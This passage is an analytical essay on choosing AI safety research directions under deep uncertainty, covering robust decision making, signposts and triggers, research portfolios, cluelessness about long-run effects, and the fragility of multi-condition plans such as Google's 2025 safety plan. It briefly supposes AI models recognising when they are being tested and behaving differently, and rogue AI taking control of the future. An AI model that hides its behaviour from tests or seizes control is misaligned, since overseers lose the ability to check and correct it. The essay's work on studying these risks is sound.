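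The subsidy alone and doing nothing consistently gave worse results than the tax alone or the tax and subsidy combined. The tax alone did best when new technology spread easily or climate damage was small, and the combination did best otherwise. The combination did only slightly worse than the tax alone in futures that favoured the tax, while the tax alone could do much worse in the other futures. This was a good reason to prefer the combination without knowing which future would arrive. The researchers then used a computer to search for futures that would contradict their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones.

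The team of five could do a rough version of this on a whiteboard. It might propose building evaluation tools, then test that plan against twenty futures that differ in how AI works, who controls it and who sees the test results. Suppose it finds that the tools fail in nearly every future where models can recognise a test or where companies can keep a bad result secret. The team could then add work on test recognition, cooperate only with companies that agree to let the results be published, and test the revised plan against the same futures.

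Analysts who use Lempert's method often judge a strategy's robustness by how wide a range of assumptions it does well enough under. For example, the team might set 4 as an acceptable expected value and try every possible set of weights for the three scenarios in the table. Evaluation reaches 4 under all of them, current models under 83 per cent of them and theory under 73 per cent. Members with very different forecasts could therefore all accept evaluation, although philosophers dispute whether it is rational to settle for an acceptable result.

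### Signposts and triggers

A plan can be wrong about the next three years and still work if the team notices in time and changes it. In the same handbook, Warren Walker, Vincent Marchau and Jan Kwakkel describe a method for this called dynamic adaptive planning. Planners write an initial plan and list the conditions it needs to succeed. They immediately address the weaknesses they can already see. For the rest, they choose signposts (developments to watch) and triggers (the levels or events at which they will act). They also prepare the responses in advance, so that nobody has to design them in a crisis.

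Their example is a simplified plan for Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport. The airport's long-term vision assumed that air travel would keep growing. Walker and his colleagues changed the goal to keeping the airport's market share, which it could achieve even if air travel declined. They would start designing a new runway early but put off building it. A design costs far less than a runway, and having the design ready shortens the wait if the airport turns out to need the runway.

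An invented plan for the team of five might look like this:

| What the plan assumes | Signpost | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models behave in tests as they do in use | How often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested | One test run in ten | Two researchers move to methods for making tests harder to recognise |
| Companies allow outside testing before release | How many leading companies give access | Fewer than two | The team redesigns its tests for models already on the market |
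| Leading systems still use today's methods | How new systems work | A system of another kind matches the best existing one | The team stops starting new projects and reconsiders the whole plan |

The team can also act before any trigger occurs. It could help regulators write rules on access for outside testers, which would make the second assumption less likely to fail. Planners call this a shaping action. Having one researcher keep up with theory would be a hedging action, because it limits the loss if the third assumption fails.

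Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend clear triggers for reconsidering plans about AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They suggest that planners who expect AGI to take a long time should revisit that assumption if AI systems independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of this RAND report's text, while the researchers directed the models, checked the facts and citations, and revised the drafts. They present the report as a synthesis of published work, so its recommendations rest only on the arguments given for them.

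Sarma and colleagues are also wary of treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and governments did not change policy dramatically after any one of these events. People find it hard to set the right threshold in advance, and then argue about what it means when a system crosses it.

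The indicators also go out of date quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI, which maintains the problems, had declared the hardest tier saturated. A funder who checked this indicator once a year could have missed the whole change.

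Small teams can use triggers more easily than governments can. Five people can agree in January to reassign two of them if a measurement passes 10 per cent, without anyone else's approval. They still need enough warning. If hiring and training a specialist takes nine months, an event six months before the work is needed is a poor trigger for starting to hire. Secrecy makes this worse, because companies and governments may not reveal the developments a strategist most wants to watch until it is too late to prepare.

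### A portfolio for a whole field

Researchers who each make a robust choice can produce a field that is not robust. Suppose twelve teams face the same table, their scores simply add up, and each team chooses evaluation because it has the best worst case:

| How the twelve teams divide | Methods continue | New paradigm | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on evaluation | 72 | 48 | 72 |
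| All on current models | 120 | 24 | 60 |
| Six on current models, five on theory, one on evaluation | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The mixed field scores 66 whichever future occurs. No other division of the twelve teams has a better worst case, and only one of its teams works on evaluation. A single team favors evaluation as a compromise because it can pursue only one direction. A field can assign different teams to different futures, so specialists protect it better than twelve teams all working on evaluation would.

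A researcher should therefore consider what everyone else is doing. If eleven teams already work on current models, the field's lowest total is 22, which occurs if a new paradigm arrives. A twelfth team would raise that minimum to 24 by joining them, to 26 by working on evaluation, or to 32 by working on theory. Theory protects the field most, even though it was the riskiest choice for a team considered alone.

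Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argues that groups across the field should start from different assumptions because nobody knows how future AI will work. Some of their work will therefore probably turn out to be useless. She considers a research direction worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that other groups leave out. She compares groups by how closely they expect future systems to resemble present ones, whether they want to specify goals directly or have systems learn them from data, and whether they study one unified agent or a system built from separate parts.

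Krakovna gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical research was controversial but, she thought, quite useful to the field because it relied on a combination of assumptions that nobody else was exploring. She also listed assumptions that few people were working on, such as AI systems being made of many separately trained modules. She suggested that funders keep bringing in people with different backgrounds, and mentioned choosing grants by lottery after rejecting weak applications.

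Her test helps a funder find gaps but not decide how much to spend on each. Most of the difficulty is in judging which assumptions are "reasonable", because the value of covering an assumption depends on how likely it is to be true and whether research would help if it were. The assumption that future systems would resemble existing ones has held up fairly well since 2017, so a funder who had given every assumption an equal share would have spent a lot on alternatives that have not arrived. That could still have been a sensible decision in 2017, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down.

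Some funders also divide their money among worldviews, meaning sets of beliefs and values that evidence may never settle. Holden Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's use of this practice in 2016 and called it worldview diversification. The funder puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible and looks for the best grants within each one.

Suppose a funder is dividing a budget between two worldviews, one in which only people alive today matter and another in which everyone who might ever live matters and a dollar would do a thousand times as much good. If the funder gives the second worldview a 1 per cent chance of being right and maximises expected value, a dollar spent on it is still worth ten times as much as a dollar spent on the first, so it receives the whole budget. Diversification prevents the largest estimate from determining the whole allocation. It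 also makes sense when the best grants under each worldview are much better than the next best, because the first million dollars spent on each then does more good than the tenth.

The funder still has to decide how much money to give each approach, and the approaches can work against each other. For example, a funder might pay one group to help a careful company stay ahead of its rivals and another to persuade governments to stop all of these companies.

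### Applications to AI

Mengesha and colleagues have come closest to doing this kind of analysis for AI. They asked what governments should be able to do in a crisis, such as contain a model after its release or organise joint action with other countries. They considered four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only scenarios that interested them, they fixed three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether the harm was intended, and looked in each class for a scenario matching each of the eight combinations.

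They then rated whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether it would be available in time, whether anything could replace it, and how much harm its use might do. They used these ratings to rank the capabilities under several decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of them. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis decisively. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 per cent.

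If the pattern held in a larger study, a government could start on the capabilities that rank highly under most rules before deciding how much risk to accept. The evidence is thin so far, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and assigned the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative.

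More generally, Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful no matter when AGI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. For research funders, the first group includes better forecasting and better measurement of what AI systems can do. They argue that building expertise and institutions is safer than betting on one technical architecture, because both remain useful after a change of paradigm. The recommendation to improve measurement supports the evaluation row in the team's table, although RAND does such evaluations itself and the report names RAND among the organisations that need more resources for the work.

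Sarma and colleagues also set out an argument against giving too much weight to early AGI. Almost any spending on safety looks justified next to a possible catastrophe, and the harm from neglecting other problems is harder to see. People who say that preparing too early does little harm compared with preparing too late may be overlooking this. Sarma and colleagues respond by favouring measures that would be useful whether or not AGI arrives early, though they admit that many of these will not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

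A more ambitious proposal, posted on an AI safety forum in 2026, is to build a computer model that generates tens of thousands of futures, so that policy organisations can test their plans against them. The proposal compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for a board game by predicting every move the opponent will make. It recommends testing a general strategy in many games instead, finding out where it fails, and preparing for those positions. It also warns that if many organisations test their plans on the same model, a fault in the model could make them all fail together.

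These projects concern governments, policy organisations and planning in general. Nobody appears to have published a Robust Decision Making analysis of a portfolio of AI safety research, probably because the method needs some account of how actions lead to results. Water planners can simulate how much water a new reservoir would hold in a dry year, but there is no comparable model for estimating how much safer the world would be if a funder moved five people from interpretability to theory.

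### Who chooses the scenarios

A strategist who avoids forecasts still has to decide which futures to consider, and this can determine which research direction they choose. Suppose the team adds a scenario in which companies ignore all test results, where current models score 4, theory scores 3 and evaluation scores 0. Evaluation then no longer has the best worst case, and current models win by maximin. Evaluation still has the smallest maximum regret, so the two rules now lead to different choices.

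Governments have made this kind of mistake with real scenarios. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, and the list gave too little weight to other threats. They propose fixing the main features of the scenarios in advance and covering every combination. This makes the choice of scenarios easier to criticise, but someone still has to pick the features.

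Lempert addresses this by having people with opposing views contribute scenarios and using a computer to look for failures that none of them thought of. This works well for unexpected combinations of known factors, but it does not help with a factor that everyone left out of the model. In the climate study, the computer could search for a counterexample only within the model's 30 inputs.

### When an acceptable result is not enough

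Robust choices can also be mediocre. Suppose that research prevents a catastrophe only if it scores at least 8, and is useless otherwise. Although evaluation has the best worst case, it then fails in all three scenarios. Research on current models succeeds if today's methods continue, and theory succeeds under a new paradigm. A strategist who expects most research to achieve nothing, and a few projects to matter enormously, should prefer projects like these two to evaluation.

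Defenders can reply that if only success counts, she should have scored the table by chances of success and then looked for robustness. The handbook on deep uncertainty supports this, since it treats defining robustness as part of framing the problem and says that no single criterion is best in every case. The reply is sound, but a single team would still be gambling. A funder is in a better position because it can back many teams. In the mixed field of twelve teams, six would succeed if today's methods continued and five would succeed under a new paradigm, while none of twelve evaluation teams would ever succeed.

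Spreading money thinly also has a disadvantage, because research often needs several people who know the same subject well, expensive equipment and years of practice. Suppose half a team can achieve only a quarter of what a whole team can. If the team of five splits equally between current models and theory, it scores 2.5 if today's methods continue, 3 under a new paradigm and 2.75 in a slowdown. It would score higher in all three scenarios if everyone worked on evaluation.

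The portfolio argument therefore applies mainly to funders and to the field as a whole. A team can usually do more by specialising and agreeing on the signposts that would make it change direction. A funder who can afford only two full teams should be reluctant to create six small ones, even if that leaves some reasonable assumptions uncovered.

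## Doubting that the long-run effects can be judged at all

The team of five can compare research directions only if it has some idea how much good each would do. A sceptic doubts that the team can tell whether a direction's total effect would be good or bad. Suppose the team publishes a reliable detector of deception in AI models. A company might use it to catch a dangerous model before release. The company might also become complacent, release its next model a year sooner, and provoke a race that ends in war. If the detector saves humanity, people may live well for millions of years, or they may spread factory farming to other planets. The team faces sign uncertainty, which means it doesn't know whether an action does more good than harm.

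The possible length of the future makes the problem much worse. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) point out in *Heuristics for clueless agents* that complex life could survive on Earth for about another billion years, and that the last stars will burn for 100 trillion years. If future people matter as much as people alive today, a strategist's effects on them could easily outweigh all the effects she sees in her lifetime. She would then have to base her choice mainly on the effects she knows least about.

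### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves starts with someone who stops to help an old woman across the road. Both arrive everywhere slightly later for the rest of the day and delay other people in turn. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then grows up, and everything that child does is a consequence of the decision to help.

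Such effects don't fade with time, because the number of changed identities grows with each generation. The good and bad effects also need not cancel out. In the simplest model, where each effect adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, the total tends to move further from zero as effects accumulate. Its average distance from zero is about 8 after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. Nobody can know whether helping the woman will turn out for the best.

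Greaves thinks this uncertainty is harmless because a person can still decide by expected value. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If the person gives both stories the same probability, they cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because the woman crosses safely. Greaves calls this kind of case simple cluelessness.

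Greaves's solution relies on the principle of indifference, under which people give possibilities equal probability when they have no more evidence for one than for another. Without limits, the principle contradicts itself. Someone who hasn't yet seen a book from an unfamiliar shelf could give a probability of one half to its being red, because it is either red or not, or one tenth, because she can think of ten colours. Greaves concludes that the principle needs restrictions, although nobody knows exactly what they are. She doesn't want to abandon it, since doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials.

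In complex cluelessness, a person has some reasons to expect one action to have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out malaria bednets. Its evaluators count the young children whose lives it saves, but saving them also affects the size of the population, and serious people disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. Outside funding for health care might also make citizens less likely to demand it from their governments.

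The opposite effects need not cancel here, because the arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical. The arguments that the world is overpopulated rest on different evidence from the arguments that it is underpopulated, so there is no reason to assume they are equally strong. Similarly, having the deception detector might make a company complacent, but there is no corresponding argument that not having it would. The team therefore can't assume that the risk of complacency exactly offsets the benefit of catching a bad model.

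Greaves is unsure how much complex cluelessness should trouble anyone. People choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children also face conflicting reasons that they can't weigh precisely, and most of them manage without despair. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Thorstad and Mogensen keep the distinction but think that few everyday choices involve only simple cluelessness. Getting up early, for instance, will probably help someone get more done, which is a specific reason to expect lasting effects.

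### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Suppose a project is worth +1 if it helps and −1 if it does harm, and the chance that it helps is *p*. Its expected value is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

A strategist who puts *p* at 0.55 gets an expected value of 0.1 for the project and should go ahead, since doing nothing scores 0. But suppose her evidence fits any value from 0.4 to 0.6 equally well. Some philosophers would have her keep the whole range, an approach called imprecise probability. The project's expected value then runs from −0.2 to +0.2. It is better than doing nothing at some values of *p* and worse at others, so she can't rank the two.

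This is different from a tie, which any small bonus would break. If someone improves the project by 0.05, its expected value ranges from −0.15 to +0.25, and she still can't rank it against doing nothing. But she can rank the improved project above the original, because it is better by 0.05 whatever *p* is.

Greaves considers three rules for choosing in such cases. Under a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better at every value in the range, so the strategist may either do the project or leave it. Under a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better at any value, so neither choice is permissible. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Greaves tentatively prefers the third rule because it best explains why people find such decisions uncomfortable.

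Thorstad and Mogensen find all three kinds of rule unsatisfactory when the ranges of probabilities are very wide. A liberal rule would let someone spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park, because some probability in the range would favour it. A restrictive rule would forbid nearly everything, and the third kind would give no guidance on most choices.

A strategist can sometimes avoid the problem by hedging. Suppose a second project has an expected value of 1.1 − 2*p*, so it does best where the first does worst. Its expected value ranges from −0.1 to +0.3, so she can't rank it against doing nothing either. But if she puts half her money into each project, the expected value is 0.05 at every value of *p*. To find such a pair, she has to know that the same unknown affects both projects in opposite directions.

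*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends spreading money and careers across causes, partly because their effects are so unclear. A commenter objected that someone who has no idea whether a cause is good has no reason to give any support to it or its opposite. The objection is correct for total ignorance, since diversification requires some knowledge of how the effects of different projects are related.

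### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A careful strategist might try to narrow the range by studying the future in more detail. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that this won't be enough, because of what he calls unawareness. People know some possible outcomes only in vague terms and have never thought of others. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer an action because of its total consequences, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
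2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such grounds.
3. Everyone's understanding of total consequences is that coarse.

It follows that if everyone's welfare counts equally, nobody is justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences.

Dividing the future more finely helps only a little. Each combination of answers to Cotton-Barratt's fifteen questions still covers both wonderful and terrible worlds, so the team would have to guess how common the terrible ones are in each combination.

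The team could group together everything it hasn't thought of and assume that the good and bad surprises cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that each new discovery undermines this assumption. Suppose a campaigner for AI welfare realises that public sympathy might help a hostile AI take power. She now has some reason to expect more bad surprises, but she can't tell how many. She also can't treat the dangers she has noticed as a fair sample of all the dangers, because people tend to notice what interests them or what their friends discuss. DiGiovanni adds that people trying to improve the whole future have often discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

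He tests the argument on AI control, research on preventing harm from AI systems that may have the wrong goals. In one comparison, he holds the effects of the research fixed and changes only the value of a future run by benevolent humans:

| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI controls the future | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
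| Benevolent humans control it | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans control it | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research prevents a takeover equally often under both estimates, but under the second it does harm overall. That result depends on valuing a future under benevolent humans below one under a rogue AI, which many people would reject. Another of his comparisons avoids that assumption by valuing the human future at 0.6 and the rogue AI's at 0.1. In it, the research lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points. If benevolent humans take control whenever a takeover is avoided, the research raises expected value by 0.0010. If four fifths of the avoided takeovers instead lead to other outcomes worth −0.2, and the rest to benevolent human control, it lowers expected value by 0.0003.

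These figures are deliberately rough guesses. They show that the sign can change, but not that the unfavourable estimates deserve as much attention as the favourable ones. In 2021, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the unfavourable estimates deserve less, at least for efforts to reduce AI risk. They thought no reasonable range would include a probability implying that such efforts saved only 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, the whole range lies above zero and the strategist can act. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how often such efforts could backfire.

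### Evidence from AI safety work

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that whenever he investigated the long-run value of an AI-related intervention, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. Almost all the work he supported was therefore indirect, such as producing knowledge and training people.

His testimony deserves some weight, because a grantmaker has good reason to want to find projects worth funding. But "nearly as likely" could describe a project with a 51 per cent chance of helping. If the possible gain and loss are equal, that project has a small positive expected value, and the strategist doesn't need imprecise probabilities. Indirect work has the same problem, since a person trained for safety research may later build more capable AI.

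A safety researcher who discussed this testimony thought it applied mainly to AI governance, and that most technical safety research was either helpful or harmless. He gave the example of studying what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in a computer and reverses an AI's goal. It is hard to see how thinking about this could be worse than ignoring it. His opponent replied that even a useful publication could draw attention away from more important risks, and that learning about such dangers had made him less certain about nearly every intervention.

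The researcher compared this attitude to a firefighter refusing to spray a burning wall because anything might happen if it gets wet. He thought a vague possibility of harm should not count against a clear benefit, and that cluelessness arises only when there is a strong case on both sides. This is a sensible rule for dangers that someone has merely imagined. DiGiovanni would answer that the most important dangers may be ones nobody has described clearly enough to compare.

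AI safety also has cases where the possible harm is specific. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* cites Open Philanthropy's early multimillion-dollar grant to OpenAI, which may have increased the risk of extinction by helping to establish a company that now competes to build the most powerful AI. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed without the money, so the funders still can't tell whether the grant helped or hurt. The same doubt applies to technical work, because people disagree about whether safety research speeds up capability.

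### The case for a best guess

Some critics think imprecise probabilities are no help to someone who has to act. They argue that, as with the toy table, any choice the team makes implies some judgement of the odds, so it may as well state its best guess and act on it. Many critics of scepticism go further and hold that a rational person should have a definite probability for everything, however weak the evidence.

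Stating a guess makes it easier for other people to criticise, but DiGiovanni answers that having to choose gives nobody a reason to think one choice is better. Someone forced to bet on whether an unknown language has an even number of verbs will pick an answer, but may learn nothing about the language by doing so. Thorstad and Mogensen add that the best guess can depend on differences in probability too small for anyone to judge reliably. For example, if getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe, a person should get up early, unless sleeping in has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a similar one.

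Critics also argue that people who refuse to rank their options can end up worse off. Suppose a funder can't rank projects A and B. She exchanges A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A. Each exchange was permissible, but she ends up with a worse project than she started with. She could avoid this by remembering that she once had A and refusing the second exchange. The argument therefore also assumes that only the options ahead of her should affect her choice. DiGiovanni finds that assumption much less plausible than his first premise.

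One commenter proposed a simpler reason to ignore the problem. If the sceptic is wrong, the strategist should do what looks best. If the sceptic is right, nothing else is better, so she loses nothing by doing it anyway. This argument works for someone who cares only about total consequences, but most people also care about honesty, their families and those who are suffering now. For them, a bet on the distant future sacrifices something they value, even if its total consequences are impossible to judge.

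*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that DiGiovanni's first premise lets people reach the idealised verdict indirectly. A patient does this when she trusts a treatment because it has worked for thousands of others, though she couldn't list its effects on her body. A strategist could do the same if one kind of research had a long record of good results, but she has no such record for effects over centuries.

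### Heuristics and acceptable results

Thorstad and Mogensen accept that people who are clueless about long-run effects often can't work out which action is best, but think they can still decide rationally. They use Simon's distinction between the quality of a decision and the quality of the procedure behind it. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should ignore the distant future, because thinking about it would take too long and probably wouldn't improve her choice. Someone with $500 to give away should let a better-informed organisation decide or, failing that, make a quick comparison. Someone with a billion dollars should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-run effects.

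This is a good answer for the person in bed, who has ordinary reasons to get up. It is less helpful to a funder whose only reason for a grant is its effect on the distant future, because ignoring that effect leaves her no reason to make the grant. Thorstad and Mogensen partly accept this limit, saying that some paralysis may be appropriate in large attempts to shape the long-term future and that such decisions should be difficult.

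They still think that well-funded strategists can probably do better by modelling the long run, but they also explain why such models are unreliable. The models need many variables and many assumptions that data don't support, and nobody can test their predictions. DiGiovanni makes a related objection to simple rules. The fact that a rule favours interpretability research doesn't explain why the research would have better total consequences. Someone would have to show that following the rule tends to lead to actions with good long-run effects.

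Mogensen and Thorstad have also defended robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough under a wide range of plausible assumptions. Robust Decision Making is a procedure for finding such options. The norm of robust satisficing is the stronger claim that people facing deep uncertainty ought to choose this way, even if they could have tried to maximise expected value.

The choice of what counts as "well enough" can change which option the norm favours. In the example where *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, suppose the strategist will accept any option whose expected value is not negative. Doing nothing passes at every value of *p*, while the project passes in only half of the range, so the norm favours doing nothing. If she instead requires an expected value of at least 0.1, doing nothing always fails and the project passes in a quarter of the range, so the norm favours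 the project.

Measuring the range of probabilities raises another difficulty. Saying that the project passes in "half" of the range treats equal stretches of probability as equally important. A strategist who had no basis for choosing a single probability may have no basis for weighting them equally either. She avoids this difficulty only when an option is acceptable under every assumption she takes seriously.

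Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, applies the same approach to organisations. London needs a higher wall along the Thames to last until 2100, but climate models can't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. A wall that is too low could lead to a catastrophic flood, and one that is too high would waste taxpayers' money. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that methods for deep uncertainty, such as those the Thames project used, are heuristics suited to institutions. Institutions can do more analysis than individuals, but they decide as groups, and their members often can't agree on what would be satisfactory.

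This is a plausible account of how a funder might choose between projects that all aim at a known good. London's planners don't know how high the water will rise, but they know that flooding is bad and that a higher wall keeps out more water. A strategist who wants to improve the distant future may not know whether her work will make it better or worse. The defence of ordinary decisions applies to her work only where she has good evidence that it will make the future better.

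### What a sceptic could still do

People who doubt that they can judge the total consequences of their actions still have other reasons to act. A strategist can refuse to deceive the public, keep her promises to her funders, and help people who are suffering now. An engineer who learns that her company's model can break into hospitals' computers has a duty to warn the hospitals, and she doesn't need to estimate what effects her warning will have a million years from now.

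A strategist could also set aside the effects she is clueless about and base her decision on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks anyone who accepts this way of comparing actions should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* likewise leans towards work whose effects are easier to follow, such as caring for family or local animals. It concedes that even a small kindness could do harm, since a child helped after a fall might grow up to be a tyrant. Greaves would treat that worry as simple cluelessness, because a child left without help might also become a tyrant.

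Near-term reasons may still support a good deal of AI safety research. If AGI could arrive within a few years, a catastrophe would kill people who are alive today, and preventing it would be worthwhile whatever happened in later centuries. The team could justify its deception detector in the same way if the detector protected patients or bank customers from AI systems already in use. The team would still have to ask whether companies would respond by taking greater risks, but it could check by watching what they did over the next two or three years.

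Some strategists might prefer to save their money until they understand the problem better. DiGiovanni suggests this as an option for people who accept his first two premises but think the third does not apply to some cautious actions. Thorstad and Mogensen raise the difficulty that gathering evidence also has unknown long-run effects. A funder who waits may learn which projects do harm, or may find that the decisions she hoped to influence have already been made.

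## How quickly long plans become unlikely to work

A funder who decides not to wait has to judge how likely a plan is to succeed. Suppose the plan needs eight things to go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance. If they are independent, meaning that knowing how one turned out wouldn't change her estimate of the others, the chance that all eight go right is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 17 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of the whole plan, she would need to be almost 99 per cent sure of each part.

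A conjunctive plan is one that fails if any of its conditions fails. People who plan backward from a distant goal often end up with one, because each step depends on the one before it. This weakness helps explain why others, such as Dmitry Vaintrob, prefer local rules. But a researcher who follows local rules also depends on several conditions, though she hasn't written them down. For example, her findings must hold for later systems, and somebody must use them.

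### Eight conditions in Google's plan

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* applies this reasoning to the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which its writer considers the best from any leading AI company. The writer finds eight conditions in it:

1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. When a stronger capability appears, people have enough time to work out how to make it safe.
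3. Google or someone else can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out a model's dangerous capabilities if it has any.
5. Google can align the AI systems that help with alignment research, or people can easily spot misalignment in them, or these systems do not need to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment research instead of on something more profitable.
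7. An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten human survival.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

The writer gives no probabilities, but says that some conditions seem likely and others questionable, and that the plan depends on many more. If each of the eight conditions independently had an 80 per cent chance of being met, Google's plan would have a 17 per cent chance of working.

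The fifth condition is less demanding than it looks because any of three things would satisfy it. If the three were independent and each had a 40 per cent chance, the condition would have a 78 per cent chance of being met. The writer would like to see more conditions that can be met in several ways.

The 17 per cent also assumes that Google never changes the plan. Suppose instead that half the time a condition fails, Google notices and finds a substitute. Each stage then has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding instead of 80, and the whole plan's chance rises from 17 to 43 per cent. How much this helps depends on which condition fails. Google would probably notice a sudden jump in capabilities. But if its tests missed a dangerous ability, the results would look reassuring and nobody would have reason to look for a substitute.

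### Conditions that hold or fail together

The eight conditions are unlikely to be independent. For instance, gradual progress would leave more time to make new capabilities safe. If alignment turns out to be easy, a fairly weak AI could solve it. Such an AI is also less likely to be a threat, so conditions 7 and 8 would probably hold together.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the good one, each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and in the bad one, 65 per cent. Within each world, the conditions are independent. Each still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold is

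½ × 0.95⁸ + ½ × 0.65⁸ ≈ ½ × (0.663 + 0.032) ≈ 0.35.

This is twice the earlier figure. Each condition that holds makes it more likely that the strategist is in the good world, and so makes the remaining conditions more likely too. Once seven have held, she can be 93 per cent sure of being in the good world, and the chance that the eighth holds is also about 93 per cent.

Dependence between conditions can also make the plan less likely to work. An AI that can do alignment research can probably speed up capability research too, so condition 2 may be less likely to hold if condition 8 does.

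A plan's chance of working depends on how much its conditions tend to fail together. Suppose a plan needs eight conditions to hold, and each fails in 10 of 100 equally likely futures. If all eight fail in the same 10 futures, the plan works in the other 90. If no two fail in the same future, the plan fails in 80 futures and works in 20. A strategist who knows only that each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding can therefore say only that the plan's chance of working is between 20 and 90 per cent.

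The number of conditions a plan depends on is only a rough guide to its chance of working, because some conditions are likelier to hold than others. Three independent conditions at 60 per cent each have a 22 per cent chance of all holding, while eight at 95 per cent each have a 66 per cent chance. The breadth-first post uses the number of conditions as a rule of thumb, but acknowledges in a footnote that the joint probability is what matters.

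### The multiple stage fallacy

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how someone can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into stages. In August 2015, the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which made the chance of nomination at most 2 per cent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

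Trump's nomination doesn't prove that 2 per cent was too low, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital makes a narrower criticism. A world in which Trump had won the early contests was one in which he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed, so his chances in the later stages should have been higher too. The correct rule for three stages is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

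Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's stages gives the exact probability that the whole plan works, provided each stage's probability assumes that every earlier stage succeeded. It is a mistake to use the probability that a later stage seems to have today.

People can make this mistake even when they know the rule, because it is hard to imagine how much a surprising success would change their minds. Some evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts' predictions. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised experts who drew on many different ideas, they changed their beliefs about 59 per cent as much as probability theory required. Experts committed to one big idea changed theirs 19 per cent as much as required. If experts change their minds too little after real surprises, they probably do no better with imagined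 ones.

An analyst can also list a stage that turns out to be unnecessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates beforehand that there was no fight. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can lower the answer by adding stages. Suppose a strategist gives an 80 per cent chance that Google's tests will give enough warning. She then divides this into conditions 3 and 4, gives each 80 per cent, and gets 64 per cent. Nothing about the tests has changed, so at least one of her numbers was wrong. If the two conditions were independent, each would need about 89 per cent to match her first answer.

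The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this way of estimating probabilities "a doomed methodology" and concluded that nobody should use it, which seems too strong. The calculation with two worlds also multiplies eight probabilities, but it avoids the main error by allowing for dependence. A strategist who refuses to multiply has to rely on her overall impression of the plan, which can be just as misleading.

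People who count alternative routes can make the opposite error and overestimate a plan's chance of success. If a plan has ten independent routes to success, each with a 2 per cent chance, its overall chance is 18 per cent. Someone who finds 2 per cent too extreme and gives each route 10 per cent gets an overall chance of 65 per cent.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

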